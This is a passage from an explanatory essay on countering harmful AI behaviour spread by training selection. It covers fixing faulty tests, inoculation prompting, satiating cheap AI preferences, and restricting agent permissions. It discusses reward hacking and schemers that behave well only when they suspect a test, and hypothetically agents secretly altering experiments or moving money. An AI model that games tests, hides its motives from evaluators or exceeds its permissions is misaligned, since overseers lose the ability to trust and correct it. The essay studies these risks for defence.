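If selection is spreading a harmful behavior, people can change what they reward or copy. Developers can fix faulty tests so that cheating no longer scores well. They can also use "inoculation prompting," which the behavioral selection post describes as changing the training instructions to match what the scoring rewards. A model that is allowed to exploit a faulty test does not learn to disobey by exploiting it. Outside the laboratory, safety rules and liability can make dangerous systems unprofitable, and governments can forbid systems that copy themselves without supervision. Critch's boards would also need an agreement, because a company that slowed down alone might lose its market.

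These remedies can fail against a schemer, which has a reason to pass a better test too. If developers keep training a system until it passes, they may teach it to behave well only when it suspects a test. Scoring an agent's individual steps instead of its results can discourage some harmful motives, but according to the post it does not make schemers less likely.

Developers have to change a planner's goals or reduce what it can gain by pursuing them. They can't tell which goals to change from its ordinary behavior alone. *From personas to intentions: towards a science of motivations* recommends examining what happens inside a model and creating situations in which different motives would lead to different actions. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying some of a system's unintended preferences when this is easy to do. If a system's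 only goal is a high score, developers could give it one, and it would have less reason to cheat. This would not work for a system whose goal is to turn as much of the world as possible into paperclips.

Limiting what an agent can do helps whichever explanation is right. An agent that cannot edit an experiment cannot secretly alter it, whether from habit or by design, and one that cannot move money cannot steal it. But such limits also make agents slower and less useful. Companies that remove the limits may outgrow those that keep them, so the limits may need protection from selection among companies.
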